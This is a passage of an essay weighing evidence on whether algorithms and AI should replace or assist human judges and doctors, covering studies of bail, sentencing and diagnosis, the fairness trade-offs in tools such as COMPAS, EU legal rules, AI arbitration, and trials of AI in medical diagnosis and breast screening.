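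The most famous but least secure evidence of this kind is a 2011 analysis by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. Prisoners won about 65% of the rulings at the start of each session, almost none by its end, and about 65% again after a food break. Many readers concluded that hungry judges deny parole.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random. The judges tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they took lawyers into account. Andreas Glöckner then showed by simulation that a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break would produce much of the same pattern, because rulings in a prisoner's favor take longer. The decline is also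 suspiciously steep. The psychologist Daniel Lakens pointed out that if hunger affected decisions that strongly, people would have noticed it everywhere without statistics. Tired judges may still be somewhat harsher, but this study is not a good reason to hand parole decisions to a program.

Judges sometimes disagree because they weigh the possible mistakes differently, not because one of them has made an error. A strict judge would rather jail someone harmless than release someone dangerous, while a lenient judge would rather make the opposite mistake. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe that setting the cutoff for a "high" risk score involves the same choice. A person still has to choose the cutoff, even if a program then applies it to everyone.

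### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to study how much a program could improve on judges at one narrow task, deciding bail. Bail suited the comparison because New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court, and the records showed whether released defendants did.

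Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if they had gone free. The researchers partly solved this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a strict one 80%, and the court assigns cases more or less at random, so both see similar people. The program ranks the defendants whom the lenient judge released by risk and "jails" the riskiest until only 80% of the lenient judge's original defendants remain free. The lenient judge released everyone in that 80%, so the researchers know how each behaved and can compare them with the 80% whom the strict judge released.

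They also simulated a policy for the whole city, which required assumptions about defendants whom even lenient judges jailed. In that simulation, the program cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. It could do so while reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly means failure to appear in court, although the researchers also found reductions in violent crime.

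The judges released almost half of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released people with bad records and minor new charges. The researchers also trained a second program to predict what the judges would do. It outperformed them because it copied their usual habits without their day-to-day inconsistency.

The gains in these older results were simulated, and no judge lost the power to decide because of them. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing the judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes was a clear improvement, but whether replacing all of their decisions was better depended on how one weighs jailing against crime.

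### What happened when judges received scores

Virginia had been giving risk scores to real judges since the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. Those just below it, for whom the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration, were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore influenced sentencing, but fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative received one. Overall incarceration did not change, and the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) again found no detectable gain in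 public safety or reduction in incarceration.

Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long been lenient with the young because they consider them less blameworthy. If judges had followed every recommendation, young offenders would have become 15 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older offenders. The actual increase was 4 points. A researcher who counts each lenient sentence for a risky 19-year-old as a failed prediction will overestimate how much a program could improve on the judge. The judge may have predicted the risk accurately and given weight to other considerations as well.

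Bail leaves less room for blame, and the best experiment on bail is also discouraging. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen subset. Judges who saw its recommendation agreed with it about 6 percentage points more often, but their error rate did not change. The researchers estimated that the tool alone would have done worse than the judges, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. A language model tested in the judges' place also did worse, though it dated from 2024 or earlier. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a second randomized trial of the assessment, in Utah, to look for ways to improve it.

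The Wisconsin and New York results are compatible, because the New York program was a far more elaborate model than a nine-factor checklist. Researchers commonly measure such tools by the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. A coin flip gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite put six bail tools between 0.64 and 0.73. Tools that accurate are useful, but they leave plenty of room for a judge to improve on them by noticing something the form does not cover.

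Few judges seem to use that discretion well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. A court that could identify these skilled judges would have a reason to let them overrule the score and to question everyone else's overrides.

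A recommendation can also change decisions without improving anyone's prediction. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. An earlier version, Albright (2024), suggests that the recommendation protects judges from blame because they can point to it if the defendant later commits a violent crime. Elected judges have good reason to want this protection, since the public hears about people they wrongly released but almost never about those they wrongly jailed.

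### How a model learns past bias

A risk model is a formula fitted to old cases. Its designers collect what courts knew about each defendant and what happened afterwards, and a computer adjusts the formula until its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The weak point is that the records show only who was caught, while courts want to know who will commit a crime.

Suppose 10% of the residents of two neighborhoods commit some offense each year, and the police catch 20% of offenders in one neighborhood and 40% in the other, where they patrol more. The arrest rates will be 2% and 4%. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate people in the heavily patrolled neighborhood as twice as dangerous, although they behave no differently. Testing the model against new arrest records will not expose the mistake, because those records have the same flaw. If the police then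 use the scores to send more patrols to the same streets, next year's data will seem to confirm the scores.

Deleting race from the inputs doesn't solve this, since prior arrests, address and age can stand in for it. Deleting a characteristic can even create unfairness. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a formula that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. Missed court dates are a better outcome to predict than arrests, because the court records every absence and police patrols don't affect the count.

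Judges read the same arrest records and add their own prejudices. In Virginia, they treated white defendants with high risk scores more leniently than black defendants with the same scores.

Replacing many judges with one program that makes just as many mistakes can cause those mistakes to fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose every judge in a county wrongly jails one harmless defendant in five, each misled by different things. A harmless defendant who appears before three of them on separate occasions has a 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 chance, or 0.8%, of being jailed every time. If one program with the same error rate replaces the judges, it will probably misread that person's record in the same way at each hearing, and the chance is close to 20%. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman discuss a version of this problem, in which people are shut out of a whole range of opportunities, in *The Algorithmic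 Leviathan* (2022).

As with hiring, one program is easier to test than two hundred people, and one update can correct it everywhere. A defendant's chance of getting a kinder judge is also hard to defend as justice, since another defendant gets the harsh one. But when judges decide similar cases differently, a higher court learns that the rule is unclear. A program that gives the same wrong answer every time removes that warning, because it produces no conflicting decisions for anyone to appeal.

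### COMPAS and the conflict between fairness measures

In May 2016, the news organization ProPublica accused COMPAS, a risk tool sold by Northpointe, of bias against black defendants. Its reporters had obtained scores for thousands of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked who reoffended within two years. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) recounts that the overall error rate was similar for black and white defendants, but the types of error differed. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

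Northpointe answered that a high score meant much the same thing for both groups. Among defendants the tool rated as higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend. Both sides' figures were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that a tool that meets Northpointe's standard will generally fail ProPublica's when the groups reoffend at different rates.

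The proof needs only four quantities for each group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of defendants who reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend.

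In a group of *N* defendants, *Np* reoffend, and the tool correctly labels *Np*(1 − FNR) of them high-risk. Call this number TP, for true positives. The other *N*(1 − *p*) do not reoffend, and the tool wrongly labels *N*(1 − *p*) × FPR of them high-risk. Call this number FP. By definition, PPV = TP/(TP + FP), which rearranges to FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Substituting the expressions for FP and TP gives

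*N*(1 − *p*) × FPR = *Np*(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and dividing both sides by *N*(1 − *p*) gives Chouldechova's formula:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, everything on the right is equal except *p*/(1 − *p*), so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate. Here is an example with invented numbers:

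| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labeled high-risk | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders labeled high-risk | 200 | 120 |
| PPV | 300 of 500 = 60% | 180 of 300 = 60% |
| FNR | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 300 = 40% |
| FPR | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 700 = 17% |

Among people who do not reoffend, members of group A are more than twice as likely as members of the other group to be labeled high-risk, although the label is equally reliable in both groups. To bring A's false positive rate down to 17% while keeping its PPV at 60%, the tool could label only about 129 of A's 500 reoffenders high-risk, and would miss 74% of them instead of 40%. The alternative is to let the label's reliability differ between the groups.

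The formula also fits the figures in the real dispute. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates and ProPublica's figures for the other quantities, the formula gives false positive rates of 44% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, within about a point of what ProPublica reported.

Mathematics can't determine which measure matters more. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns against treating equal false positive rates as the goal, because a designer can equalize them by making the scores for black defendants barely better than random, which would help nobody. But a harmless defendant can still be jailed on a well-calibrated score. How much a false positive matters depends on what a high score leads to. If it leads to a place in a drug treatment program, the defendant loses some time, but if it leads to detention,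 he can lose a job or custody of a child. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) treats whether to predict at all, which outcome to predict and how to measure accuracy as moral choices too.

The formula applies to any sorting of defendants into high and low risk, so a human judge faces the same conflict as a machine. The main difference is that a judge's error rates are harder to compute. The conflict does not fade gradually as prediction improves. It disappears only if the base rates become equal or prediction becomes perfect, so a machine that predicts better than human judges would still face it. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

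### Judgment by someone who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, the people who pass certain kinds of judgment should also be liable to face it. A juror who convicts a neighbor of theft could one day be on trial too, but a program could not, since it has no liberty to lose. This objection would apply even to a program that never convicted an innocent person.

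Whether the objection would still apply to a better machine depends on why role reversal is valuable. One answer is that people who could face punishment themselves will be more careful about imposing it. If so, a machine with a better record would defeat the objection. The other answer is that punishment is something equals do to one another, so a community that hands it over to a device has stopped treating the defendant as a member. In that case, the objection would apply however well the machine judged, because it concerns who is judging.

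The argument is also open to doubt. A federal judge with a salary for life is unlikely to face a drug charge in a poor county, so the reversal of roles is often only theoretical. The citizens who vote for a sentencing program would also live under it, so they are arguably the ones judging. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that citizens already live under the criminal code, yet nobody thinks this makes juries unnecessary. Writing a general rule is easier than looking at one person and applying it. The argument is most persuasive for conviction and punishment, where the court condemns someone in the community's name, and it has little force when the question is whether a parking meter had run out.

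### Mercy and language models

Mercy means punishing someone less than the rules allow. A program seems badly suited to it, and the first experiments with language models appear to confirm this.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The experiment involved deciding an appeal in an invented war crimes case, with variations in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions, but precedent did not. The opposite was true of GPT-4o, and of law students in the earlier study. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

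GPT-4o is several generations old, but later work has found the same pattern. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner reported an experiment on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors of fact or law, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes. He did not consider this a victory for the models. He noted that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

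His question assumes that experienced judges bend the rules wisely. In the war crimes experiment, they bent them for a more likeable defendant, though likeability was legally irrelevant. Such leniency is sometimes merciful, but it can also give a handsome defendant a shorter sentence than an ugly one. The Virginia judges used the same discretion to spare the young and to favor white offenders. A court that wants to spare the young without favoring white offenders would do well to put that leniency in writing, for example as a discount for defendants under 23, which a program can apply more evenly than any judge.

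No one can write instructions for a case that nobody foresaw. A good judge can see that a rule is about to have an effect its drafters never intended and can refuse to apply it. Future models may learn to recognize such cases, and prompts that failed with one model in 2025 are weak evidence of what designers could train a model to do. So part of the objection is about how well models perform. The rest is about who has the authority to make an exception. When a governor grants a pardon, a person with power over the offender chooses not to use all of it. An identical reduction from a formula would feel more like getting back something the offender was owed.

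### Reasons that a defendant can challenge

Weizenbaum's complaint from 1972 came up in court four decades later. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine how the tool weighed its factors, because Northpointe kept that secret. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the scores don't determine the sentence and judges receive written warnings about the tool's limits.

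Loomis objected that the score was secret, so he couldn't check whether it was right about him. Greater accuracy would not have solved that problem, but courts can use tools that aren't secret. A defendant's lawyer can work out a Public Safety Assessment score by hand and show that the clerk counted a conviction twice, but can't check a judge's impression of the defendant's face in the same way.

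Language models can write fluent reasons for any result, and Posner rightly said in his lecture that it is unclear whether those reasons produce the models' decisions. The human judges in the original war crimes experiment, by Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, did no better. Sympathy influenced their decisions, but they never mentioned it in their written reasons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite similar evidence from trademark law, where federal courts claim to weigh as many as thirteen factors but only two appear to affect the outcome.

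Written reasons are useful even when they did not cause a decision, because an appeals court can test whether they support it. A court can test a machine's reasons in the same way. But a person can also be held responsible for their reasons, which matters if a harm leaves nobody to blame. This problem is more acute with weapons. For cases so close that they could go either way, Posner prefers "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Weizenbaum had written that computers could flip coins in more sophisticated ways than the most patient human being, but both men considered that irrelevant.

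Judges are already consulting language models, mostly in smaller ways. One federal appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and publicly disclosed doing so. Pruss and Allen's *Against AI Jurisprudence* disputes the idea behind such experiments, that a model can supply objective evidence of what legal words mean. In February 2026, after a trial judge told a newspaper about using AI, a federal appeals court gave a blunter warning, quoting a senator's remark that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

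### A right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that any of these objections, even if sound, would give people a right to a human judge. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for decisions that fit the individual, and side effects on others. He finds that none supports a general right. Machines are sometimes more accurate, and human officials often decide quickly, opaquely and by category. He would limit the use of machines where prediction doesn't work, and in other cases give people a legally enforceable right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

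Huq's argument is strong against a right that covers everything from welfare payments to parole, but weaker against one limited to criminal conviction and punishment, where the claim about equals does not depend on how well officials perform. A defendant could also have both a right to a sound score and a right to have a person decide what to do about it.

European law already contains something like the broad right. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. A separate directive with a similar restriction mostly covers police, prosecutors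 and criminal courts.

The word "alone" could have let almost any institution avoid the rule by having an employee approve the machine's output. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a judge who always follows a risk score does not make the decision a human one. However, in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions that permit automated decisions, and Britain had relaxed its own version earlier that year.

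The EU's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The same applies to AI used in arbitration and similar procedures if they have legal effects for the parties. Purely administrative uses, such as removing names from judgments, are exempt. Developers of high-risk systems must provide for human oversight by December 2027. The Act also bans using AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality. The ban would not cover a tool that scores an offender's actual convictions.

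Recital 61 adds that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. It cites the risks of bias, error and opacity, which better programs could reduce. Like the Illinois ban on machine therapy, the rule goes further than the reasons given for it. A recital is not binding by itself, so a member state that wanted automated rulings on parking fines would face fewer obstacles than the wording suggests.

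### Arbitration by consent

Lawsuits over money differ from decisions about prison, and private arbitration, in which the parties agree to let someone other than a court decide their dispute, differs even more. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a system for construction disputes between two parties who submit everything in writing. The association trained it on past construction awards and on examples that experts had labeled.

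Both parties must opt in. The program first summarizes what each side has submitted, and the parties check the summary. It then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. In a fact sheet, the American Arbitration Association (2025), which sells the service, claims cost savings of at least 35% and time savings of 20 to 25%. These savings are modest for a technology that can draft an award in minutes, presumably because a person still has to read the case.

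Few of the principled objections apply here. Nobody is condemning a contractor in the community's name, two companies arguing over an unpaid invoice rarely want mercy, and either could have refused. The parties also correct the summary, which gives them a chance that courts seldom offer to catch a misunderstanding before it affects the result. The lawyer David Lat would extend the idea to minor public cases. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, he writes that he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" on his own traffic ticket.

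Consent means less when it is in the small print of a phone contract. Many American companies already require their customers to arbitrate, and a customer who must accept the company's arbitrator has not meaningfully chosen a machine. The human reviewer must also do real work. A Canadian court set aside an arbitrator's award for relying too heavily on AI, a decision that Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* calls apparently novel. The parties had hired a person, and would have had no such complaint if they had knowingly agreed to a machine.

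## Diagnosing patients when the machine is more accurate

A patient with chest pain either has a blocked artery or does not, and somebody usually finds out eventually. This gives "better than a person" a clearer meaning in diagnosis than in judging. Human diagnosis also leaves plenty of room for improvement. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how doctors reason with AI, cites one estimate that errors in outpatient diagnosis affect about 12 million American adults a year, and another that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year.

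### Microsoft's simulated cases

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The researchers used 304 cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which regularly prints puzzling hospital cases with their solutions. An earlier version of the paper, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how they turned each case into a step-by-step test. The doctor or program starts with a short summary and decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model that has the full case file reveals each finding only on request. If the real patient never had the test requested, the model invents a plausible result.

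MAI-DxO has a single language model play the roles of five doctors. According to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, one keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses up to three tests per round. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches the cost, and the last checks the reasoning for contradictions. One patient had weak legs, frequent falls, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 without this arrangement investigated nerve diseases, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to the patient's gastric bypass and a diet with almost no fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and found scurvy.

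MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of the journal's cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that generalist physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The 2025 version of the paper reported a fourfold advantage for the AI over experienced physicians. Letting doctors use reference materials reduces that advantage to a little over twofold, which is still very large.

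### What a simulated case leaves out

Microsoft compared its system with doctors working alone. A generalist treating one of these patients would call a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist, so the 36% figure doesn't measure how often such patients get the right diagnosis in practice.

Every patient in the journal's cases also had a disease that somebody eventually identified, and a test without healthy patients can't measure false alarms. Most people who tell a doctor they are tired have nothing rare, and many never get a diagnosis. A program that suspected scurvy whenever someone's gums bled would have done well on the case above, but it would raise many false alarms in a dentist's office.

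The case files contain only what earlier doctors noticed and wrote down. Those doctors had already pressed on the abdomen and sorted the patient's rambling story into findings. In a clinic, the best next step is often to wait a week and see what happens, but the simulation doesn't allow that.

The gap looks smaller with records of real patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists a study by Brodeur and colleagues that gave OpenAI's o1 the records of 76 emergency patients. At triage, when little is known, the model's diagnosis was right or nearly right for 67.1% of them, compared with 55.3% for physicians. allenlimd, who criticizes the study in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, points out that the difference was no longer statistically significant by admission, when both had the full results. Another study, described in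 HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), found language models good at the final diagnosis but weaker at listing possible diagnoses, which doctors need early on to choose tests.

These studies leave little doubt that machines can diagnose written cases more accurately than doctors, but it is still unclear how much better they would be in an ordinary clinic. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

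### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden has already tested AI in breast cancer screening with 105,934 women. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammograms, X-rays of the breast, and two radiologists normally read each one. The trial randomly assigned women either to this double reading or to reading with AI. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious spots for them. Reading with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

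*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) gives the trial's final results on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal mammogram and before the next one is due. These cancers tend to be aggressive. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard double-reading group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. Lund University describes this as 12% fewer, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that AI did not make screening meaningfully worse by this measure, but it does not show an improvement. False alarms were equally common in both groups.

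Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Per 10,000 women, screening found about 14 more cancers in the AI group, but there were only about 2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused trouble, and detecting those also raises the measured sensitivity. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of disease that would never have harmed the patient) or deaths from breast cancer.

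Even so, a hospital that now chooses double reading without AI needs a reason, because it would be using almost twice as much of its radiologists' time to find fewer cancers.

### The duty to use the better diagnostician

That suggests a stronger claim than permission to use the machine. If a machine is the better diagnostician, withholding it may itself be a wrong. The argument needs five premises:

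1. Anyone who takes on a patient owes that patient reasonable care in finding out what is wrong.
2. Diagnostic errors do serious harm, and fewer errors would mean less harm.
3. The machine makes fewer errors than the available doctor, with patients like this one and in a clinic like this one.
4. The clinic can afford it.
5. Using the machine does not wrong the patient, or anyone else, in a way that outweighs the errors it prevents.

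If all five premises are true, a clinic that leaves the machine switched off wrongs its patients in the same way as one that owns a CT scanner but won't use it because its physicians enjoy examining people by hand. None of the premises concerns a doctor's wish to keep diagnosing. The machine only has to be better than the doctor the patient would otherwise see. The person at risk is usually the patient, who can accept the risk of seeing a less accurate doctor, whereas a bad driver also endangers people who haven't accepted any risk.

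The law does not yet recognize such a duty. Malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with customary practice, and Sánchez observes that failing to use AI is not yet negligent because using it is not yet customary. This standard protects doctors as long as the profession as a whole is slow to adopt AI. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites a survey by the American Medical Association (AMA) in which only 17% of the physicians who used AI used it to help with diagnosis.

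The second premise is less secure than it looks, though people who reject the argument usually attack the fifth, with objections about skill, explanation and consent. An extra correct diagnosis helps only if it changes what happens to the patient, and the best evidence on whether it does comes from Kenya.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, which checks clinicians' work in the background and shows a green, yellow or red light. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an early study of nearly 40,000 visits, reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomized trial, measured how often treatment failed within 14 days. It included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who treat patients in Kenya but are not doctors. According to ReachMD,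 treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain, although the tool improved the clinicians' decisions and records.

Most people who visit a clinic get better whatever the diagnosis, so a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. Cutting failures from 2.0% to 1.7% would matter in a country of 50 million people, but detecting that reliably would take a trial several times larger. The Kenyan result is a good reason to run that trial, since it is only weak evidence that accuracy makes no difference.

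### When an override lowers accuracy

A duty to use the machine doesn't settle who should make the final decision. The usual answer is to give the doctor the machine's advice and the power to override it. The example below uses invented numbers to show why this might not help.

Suppose that among 10,000 patients, a doctor working alone would misdiagnose 1,500 and the machine 600. The doctor would correctly diagnose 240 of the 600 patients the machine gets wrong, and both would misdiagnose the other 360. That leaves 1,500 − 360 = 1,140 patients whom only the machine would diagnose correctly. If the doctor and the machine make the same mistake whenever both are wrong, their diagnoses differ for 240 + 1,140 = 1,380 patients, and the number of misdiagnoses depends on how the doctor resolves those disagreements.

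| Arrangement | Machine errors corrected | Correct answers overruled | Patients misdiagnosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor alone | – | – | 1,500 |
| Machine alone | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Doctor overrides a random half of disagreements | 120 | 570 | 1,050 |
| Doctor overrides selectively | 180 | 57 | 477 |
| Doctor overrides only when right | 240 | 0 | 360 |

A doctor who overrules the machine selectively makes it safer, but one who overrules it in a random half of their disagreements adds 450 errors to its 600. Overruling lowers accuracy whenever it replaces more correct answers than wrong ones. If a doctor corrects half of the machine's 240 mistakes in these disagreements, accuracy falls if the doctor also overrules more than 120 of its 1,140 correct answers, or about one in ten.

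The standard gets stricter as the machine improves. Suppose a later version makes only 100 mistakes, and the same doctor would have been right about 40 of them. The machine is now right and the doctor wrong about 1,440 patients. If the doctor corrects 20 of the 40 mistakes but overrules 21 of those 1,440 correct answers, the pair will be less accurate than the machine alone.

This arithmetic counts all mistakes equally, though some do more harm than others. If the doctor catches heart attacks that the machine missed but mislabels some rashes, there may be more errors but fewer deaths. A hospital could therefore let doctors add tests that the machine didn't recommend but not cancel those it did. Patients would then have more tests, some of them unnecessary.

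### How doctors use a machine's advice

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments, most outside medicine, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), an epocrates summary for clinicians, highlights that the combination did better than the human alone when the human was the better partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

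In the best-known medical example, from the same year, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Access made almost no difference to their scores, although GPT-4 alone outscored both groups. The researchers suggested that doctors had asked the model poor questions or dismissed correct answers that went against their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

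Those are old results with an old model. Two studies published in 2025, also with models that companies have since replaced, found more benefit. The same group tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment, and McDuff and colleagues tested 20 on the *New England Journal* cases, counting an answer as correct if the right disease was among the doctor's top ten. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* gives the scores:

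| Study | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (diagnosis) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 (treatment) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 (diagnosis) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Doctors with AI never outscored AI alone. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that they came very close in the treatment study but took about two more minutes per case. In McDuff's study, doctors with AI scored halfway between doctors alone and AI alone, as did the doctor in the example, who overrode the AI at random. This suggests that the real doctors had trouble telling good advice from bad, though it doesn't prove that they were choosing at random.

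Doctors can also fail by trusting the machine too much, an automation bias that weakens human oversight elsewhere too. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than any real product would have, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of what would happen in hospitals. Training may not solve the problem. In a later trial, 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned worse than those who received good advice. Doctors seem to follow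 a human expert's bad advice about as readily.

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026, Emanuel and colleagues argued from this evidence that AI alone will probably give better care than physicians with AI in mental tasks such as taking a history, diagnosing and choosing tests. They also argued that having humans check for the AI's errors in these tasks is likely to make care worse. They made an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. According to epocrates, one of the four authors runs an AI clinic company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

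John Whyte, the head of the AMA, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone would want a language model to treat them for chest pain in an emergency room. Many people would not, but if the model missed fewer heart attacks, they would have reason to reconsider. Sumant Ranji made a better objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He said hospitals have spent decades learning that higher scores on measurable steps don't always mean healthier patients, and he cited the Kenyan trial as an example.

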